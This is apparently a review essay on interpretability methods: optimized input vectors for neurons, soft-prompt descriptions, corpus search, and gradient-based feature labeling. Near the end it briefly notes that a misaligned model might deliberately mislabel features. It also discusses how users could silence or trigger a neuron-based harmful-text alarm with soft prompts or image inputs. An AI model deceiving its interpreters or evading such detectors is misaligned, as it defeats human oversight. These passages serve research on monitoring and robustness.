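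Synonyms avoid this problem but may reflect the word the embedding started from. The embeddings for the three length properties started at "accurate", and the other four started at "single". Gemma's synonyms for short answers included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and those for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both sets look like synonyms of the starting words. Asking for an "accurate" answer also closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so a synonym can score fairly well without reflecting anything the embedding learned. Other synonyms do fit the training, such as "unproductive" and "nonfunctional" for refusals.

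A word can also pass a substitution test and still mislead a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking for a "lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened Gemini's responses. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The reverse happened for long answers, where "lengthy" plainly has the right meaning but closed only 13% of the gap. So the test measures whether a word has the same effect on the model as the vector, not whether a person can tell from the word what the vector does.

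### Putting soft prompts inside sentences

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) directly tests whether the surrounding sentence matters. The project trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B respond as it would to a known instruction, such as "Be concise." In one version, the vectors came before the user's message, as usual. In the other, they filled the gap in phrases such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___.", and the phrase changed from one training step to the next.

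The usual and framed versions closed 97% and 99% of the gap between Gemma's output probabilities with and without the real instruction, but Gemma could easily describe only the framed version. When asked what the usual version meant, it gave answers such as "Rewrite.", while for the framed version it answered "Be concise." With vectors trained to produce Spanish, Gemma described the usual version in Spanish and the framed one with "Please respond in Spanish." Nearest-token decoding didn't help with the conciseness prompt. It returned "London" and fragments of other languages, with cosines of about 0.09, roughly what a random vector would reach in a model of this size.

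The project also compared which sparse autoencoder latents the vectors and the real instruction activated in layer 17. "Be concise." activated 532 latents. The usual version of the vectors activated 5 of these, and the framed version activated 36. The shared latents included some for brevity, so the improvement seems real. But 36 latents are only 7% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the project's claim that the vectors and the instruction decompose into the same features.

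One target had no original wording because it came from adding a direction to Gemma's activations, which turned its helpful tone into dramatic literary prose. The project trained soft prompts to imitate this prose. The framed version closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for the usual version. Gemma's descriptions of the framed version included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos," a name that appears to be invented. The project doesn't report testing whether these descriptions reproduce the style when given back to Gemma, so only a reader's impression supports their match with the model's behaviour.

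### Fluent definitions of random vectors

A model will also describe vectors that mean nothing. *Mapping the semantic void* reports an experiment in which GPT-J completed the phrase "A typical definition of ___ is", with randomly chosen points in embedding space filling the blank. For the average of all token embeddings, it wrote "a person who is not a member of a group". Further out, its definitions mentioned small round holes, royal families and yellowish-white things. The definitions varied most at 5 to 10 times a token's usual distance from that average. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the test to fifteen other models, which gave many of the same answers.

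Definitions are more informative for vectors close to real tokens. GPT-J still defined the embedding of "hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike after it was moved a moderate distance in one direction, and gave the stock answers only after a larger move. A fair test of any description would therefore include random vectors at the same distance from the token embeddings. If they get similar descriptions, the description gives no information about the optimized vector.

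### What carries over to neurons

The geometric argument against nearest tokens also applies to neurons, because it depends on the decoding rule, not on what the search maximizes. The task experiments can't show how strongly a given neuron can fire within the region that decodes to one word. The strawberry example suggests that the nearest word might be a better guide for neurons in early layers, but only if the vector stays close to that word. The vectors optimized for BERT's neurons did not stay close.

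None of these projects applies its description method to a vector optimized to maximize a neuron or feature. The soft prompt that imitated literary prose is the closest, since its target was derived from a direction in Gemma's activations. But it was trained to match the model's output, so its effect had to reach the last layer. A vector that maximizes a neuron in layer 5 only has to affect layer 5. Later layers may not use what distinguishes the vector, in which case the model couldn't describe it. These methods would also need a model other than BERT, which fills in blanks and doesn't write free text.

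Choosing the settings is also harder for neurons. Kongsomjit and colleagues could tune InSPEcT's layers and train their translator because they had the correct descriptions. Nobody has these for neurons, and anyone who picked the most sensible-looking of 1,024 outputs could easily be misled.

Asking the model for synonyms looks like the most practical method to borrow, because checking each synonym takes only one forward pass. A researcher could ask for fifty synonyms of an optimized vector, run each through the model, and record the neuron's activation. These synonyms would have to activate the neuron more strongly than synonyms of random vectors and of the starting word, since a list that only described the starting word could still contain a few words that activate the neuron.

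Framing could also help during the search itself, which could maximize the average activation over several sentences with the vector in the gap, rather than the activation for the vector alone. This would penalize vectors that work in only one context. It would not necessarily bring them closer to real tokens, but the framed prompts in Gemma suggest that the model might be able to describe them anyway.

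## What does the optimized vector say about the neuron on real text?

Free vectors drove BERT's neurons to an average activation of 42.5, while the best words reached only 1.28. Baeumel and colleagues mostly take this to mean that words are poor explanations. They call the optimized vectors "maximally faithful" interpretations, and argue that a word can't capture what a neuron encodes if it produces only about 3% of the activation the neuron can reach. But they also say the vectors may be adversarial inputs from a part of embedding space that text never reaches. In that case, the vectors would show little about what the neurons do when BERT processes a sentence.

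Both readings should be tested by using them to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on text that was not used to form them. Almost no one has run this test on optimized vectors, but the published figures allow a partial answer.

### Why 3% is a poor measure of faithfulness

The earlier four-token example shows what is wrong with the 3% argument. The token "red" activates that neuron more than any other token, but its activation is only 1, or 11% of the maximum of 9, so by the same argument it would be a poor explanation. The vector that reaches 9 decodes to "cat", which doesn't activate the neuron at all.

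Baeumel and colleagues also infer from the gap that the neurons are not particularly sensitive to words. But sensitivity to words depends on how much the activation varies between words, regardless of how high a free vector can push it. A neuron whose activation is about 0.1 for most words and 1.28 for "sofa" is sensitive to "sofa". They report each neuron's activation for its best word but not for ordinary words, so we can't tell how many neurons are like this.

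The simplest way to predict a neuron's activations from its optimized vector is to assume that a word activates the neuron more if its embedding points in a more similar direction. In BERT, the closest word was the most activating one for only about three of the 924 neurons. The rest of the similarity ranking might still be partly right. If the closest few hundred words activated the neuron more than average, the vector would contain some information about real text, but Baeumel and colleagues don't report whether they did.

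Single words weren't a fair test either, because BERT learned from whole passages and a single word between two markers is itself an unusual input. A neuron that responds to the second half of a comparison, for example, might barely respond to any word by itself. Adding whole sentences to the search could only raise the best activation from real text, because the single words would still be candidates. The 3% therefore applies only to isolated words, and the figure for ordinary sentences is unknown.

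This evidence fits the adversarial reading better but doesn't prove it. Optimizing for a neuron that encodes something other than words, such as a grammatical role, could also produce a vector far from every word's embedding.

### What happens when the search must use real tokens

If hard optimization alone produced gibberish, a strong search over real tokens should produce it too. Thompson and colleagues ran such a search 60 times, starting from different random prompts, on the hidden unit in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example". The table lists the triggers in some of the prompts they found. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the prompt's tokens are under Pythia, on average. For 12-token stretches of Pythia's training text, it has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1.

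| Trigger in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "ex. if" | 6.29 | 3.49 |
| "ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| "example," after a string of junk | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The trigger is recognizable in every row, even where the rest of the prompt is nonsense. Moving away from ordinary text increased activation fairly little, since the strongest prompt activated the neuron only 38% more than the fluent one in the first row. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best passages from 500 million tokens of real text, which is far less than a 33-fold gap.

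Thompson and colleagues also optimized prompts for random directions in the residual stream, 50 in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the optimized prompts scored higher than the best of 100 million tokens of real text. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the real text scored slightly higher. So even for an arbitrary direction, the search doesn't far exceed real text if the prompt has to resemble text. This may partly be because they normalized the residual stream before measuring it, which limits large values, whereas the BERT targets came from before a normalization.

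Cardoso and colleagues looked at readability more directly, using sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). A plain gradient-guided search usually produced jumbles of languages, punctuation and word fragments. Even so, the ratings of these prompts rose with activation (r = 0.645), measured relative to each latent's strongest activation in the corpus because latents differ a lot in scale. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any text in the corpus were mostly easy to interpret.

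A prompt can therefore be ungrammatical and still show what a latent responds to. When Cardoso and colleagues maximized a latent for the Marvel films and a latent for magnets together, they got "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The phrase "Stark magnet" combines both subjects, since Tony Stark is a Marvel character.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each latent had one prompt from the plain search, so the correlation is across different latents. Some latents may be easy both to maximize and to recognize, such as those that respond to a single common word. This would produce a correlation even if pushing a given latent harder never made its prompt clearer. Cardoso and colleagues also added ten latents to the sample because their prompts had beaten the corpus, which may have strengthened the correlation. The raters also saw an explanation of each latent alongside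 real examples, so they were recognizing a known pattern, which is easier than discovering one.

Making the prompts more fluent with a moderate penalty on cross-entropy barely changed the ratings, and stronger penalties reduced the activations. This is some evidence against Graham and colleagues' assumption that fluent prompts reveal more about the underlying mechanism. As they also mention, fluent prompts have the advantage of being more likely to occur in real use.

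Graham and colleagues also point out that a shortcut can be informative. If a latent fires on a word's form instead of its meaning, a prompt that exploits this reveals something true about the latent, and the same word form can appear in ordinary text. A shortcut found by optimizing a free vector can't appear there if no sequence of tokens can reproduce it.

Strong optimization alone therefore doesn't explain the gibberish from BERT. The comparison is imperfect because the models and targets differ, and the real-token prompts had 8 to 15 tokens while BERT had one free vector. Poerner and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same neurons throughout, and found that Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search but free vectors did not. This suggests that the main problem, at least in their small model, is that free vectors don't have to match real tokens.

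### When the strongest input is unrepresentative

A readable prompt can still be misleading about what a neuron responds to. The "example" neuron responds mainly to example-related phrases at activations above about 5, but many unrelated prompts also activate it up to that level. The 60 runs reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so some never got past the range where unrelated prompts also activate the neuron. A single run might therefore have shown no sign of "example".

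For another hidden unit, number 1000 in the third layer, even the strongest triggers were mixed. They included words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these had in common. The search found real tokens and activations above 4.6, the highest value in the corpus, but no single explanation.

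How much the weak activations matter depends partly on whether they affect the model's output. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of hidden-unit activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that the strongest activations, both positive and negative, have most of the effect on the output and are also the easiest to describe, which supports looking at the extremes.

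Other models seem to depend more on weak activations. In November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest 21.5%. Tigges and colleagues kept only 7.8%, and they left one part of the network, the shared expert, untouched. An account that covers only the strongest few percent of activations would leave out more of what Gemma 3 uses than of what their model uses.

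Maximizing a neuron's activation can also miss the sign that matters. Shone and Dunlap describe a gated hidden unit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose activations on real text are negative whenever its gate (the SiLU factor) is open and lets the other factor through. Maximizing its activation would favor an open gate with a positive second factor, a combination this neuron doesn't seem to produce on text. A free vector might well produce that combination, and the result would be unrelated to the neuron's normal role.

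### Are single neurons the wrong thing to visualize?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. Three years later, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) treated each neuron in Qwen3-32B as two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. It estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

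These conclusions only seem to conflict, because Baeumel and colleagues studied output coordinates, while Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap studied hidden units. Arora and colleagues found that hidden units describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder latents do, so switching to latents may not be necessary.

Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an automated project at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure, and credits better tools and newer models for the increase since then. According to the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, the 90% figure also depends on how far one goes into weak activations and what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one job with offshoots or as three jobs.

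A neuron's function may also be hard to see from its inputs. The gated unit that Shone and Dunlap describe makes the word "John" more likely in response to both a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Even a perfect search for activating inputs would return text about passwords and Gospels, and a reader would probably conclude that the neuron had no single function.

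Descriptions of hidden units have also predicted their activity fairly well. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. They also used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. When they switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values for its strong activations, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

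Random text is an easy alternative to rule out, and predicting when a rarely firing neuron will fire is harder than the 95% suggests. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages, and the model is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire on only about one in six of the flagged passages.

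Still, these descriptions yield testable predictions about text, which no optimized vector for a single neuron has yet done. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so exceeding the corpus maximum doesn't require embeddings that match no real text.

Shone and Dunlap tested prediction in a practical setting by using neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

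The BERT result is therefore weak evidence against interpreting single neurons in general. The neuron descriptions in the newer results came from other methods, so those results are equally weak evidence that optimizing free vectors would work on hidden units.

### Problems with corpus search

A list of real passages, the obvious alternative to an optimized vector, can fail the same test. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one neuron, a coordinate of BERT's final layer, seemed to respond to song meanings, dated events or objects in pockets, depending on the dataset. An explanation based on the first dataset would have poorly predicted what the neuron responded to in the others.

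The patterns in each dataset were real enough that two annotators usually agreed on them:

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The middle row is worrying because random directions in BERT's final layer have no special role. A list that makes sense to a human reader is therefore not enough to show that a direction does.

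Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that much of interpretability has this problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues note that popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

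Cardoso and colleagues cite this as an argument for optimizing inputs, since an optimized input causes the activation and can't be a coincidence in a corpus. That is true, but it rules out only one kind of error. A free vector also causes its activation, and so would a vector optimized on an untrained model. An input can activate a neuron even if the neuron doesn't respond to anything similar in text.

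Pooling several datasets into one list wouldn't fully solve the problem either. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations in one dataset with those in another, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset and hidden the other's pattern. Keeping a separate list for each dataset is safer.

Another improvement is to look at the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in Wikipedia passages used for question answering. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend appeared in both datasets and in the same direction, about twice the 3.1% we would expect if the datasets were unrelated. So some of what these neurons respond to carries over to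 new text, although most of the trends in one dataset did not.

The choice of "unseen text" matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the recent claims about clean neurons by noting that interpretability was partly meant to help anticipate behaviour in untested situations. A description that predicts activations on ordinary web pages may fail on the unusual inputs that matter most.

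### Optimizing a label to predict activations

A gradient search can also aim at prediction directly. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* does this for a feature's label, which is a softmax mixture of tokens with weights p. A language model uses the label to predict where the feature is active, and the quantity to minimize is

L = L_acc + λ₁L_ent + λ₂L_kl.

The first term measures prediction errors:

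L_acc = −(1/n) Σₜ [f(t) log m(t, p) + (1 − f(t)) log(1 − m(t, p))].

Here f(t) is 1 if the feature is active on token t and 0 if it isn't, and m(t, p) is the language model's probability that the label applies to t. For example, if the label is "animal", the feature is active on "cat", and the model's probability that the label applies to "cat" is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is also 0.9 for "table", where the feature is inactive, the loss is 2.30.

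Activation maximization has no equivalent of this second penalty. It searches for an input that makes the neuron fire and uses no information from the inputs that don't, whereas a label has to account for both kinds of input.

The other two terms keep the label readable. L_ent is the entropy penalty described earlier, and L_kl penalizes tokens to which the language model assigns low probability in the label's place. Since the search adjusts the label and not the feature's input, it can't raise the feature's activation by moving that input away from text. The mixture could still exploit quirks of the model that evaluates it, which is one reason for the extra terms.

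The method found "animal" after about 500 steps, "mamm" for mammals after about 300, and "number" for digits and number words. For a feature that detected Chinese text, it found the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the instructions to the model were in English.

In an early test with mammals, the label became "animal" because the training examples included few other animals. Half the examples were tokens where the feature was active, so mammals were common. If other animals made up 2% of the inactive half, for example, a label that wrongly included them would be wrong on only 1% of all examples. Adding more of these animals fixed the problem. For palindromes, the label became "a" because the language model couldn't recognize palindromes even when given the right label.

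The settings needed some tuning for each case, and a real neuron would be harder than these synthetic features. The method would also be limited by its data. With only the Quora questions for the BERT neuron above, it would presumably find something like "song", which would predict the activations on those questions well but fail on Wikipedia.

The paper suggests that the approach could help with safety because it uses gradient descent instead of asking a model to explain features, and a misaligned model might deliberately give bad labels. This protects only partially, since a language model still judges which tokens fit the label, and those judgements determine the gradient.

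### What the vectors can still show

An optimized vector proves that some input can drive the neuron to a certain activation, even if no word comes close. That activation is only a lower limit on the neuron's maximum, because gradient ascent may have stopped at a minor peak. The search can't prove that the neuron will stay below some level on all text, which would require a mathematical bound on its activation over every possible vector.

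Comparing the vector with real tokens also helps check the search. A free vector could have reached any token's embedding, so if the optimized vector activates the neuron less than the best token does, the search has failed, unless a limit on the vector's length excluded that token's embedding.

The range of possible activations matters most when someone can feed vectors to the model directly. Suppose a developer uses a neuron as an alarm for harmful text, similar to Shone and Dunlap's detectors. If users can only type text, a search over real tokens is the right way to test whether they could trigger or silence the alarm. But some systems accept soft prompts, and many models that take images convert them into vectors that match no token. For these inputs, a free-vector search gives some idea of how far a user could push the neuron's activation in either direction, although images may not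 be able to produce every vector that the search can.
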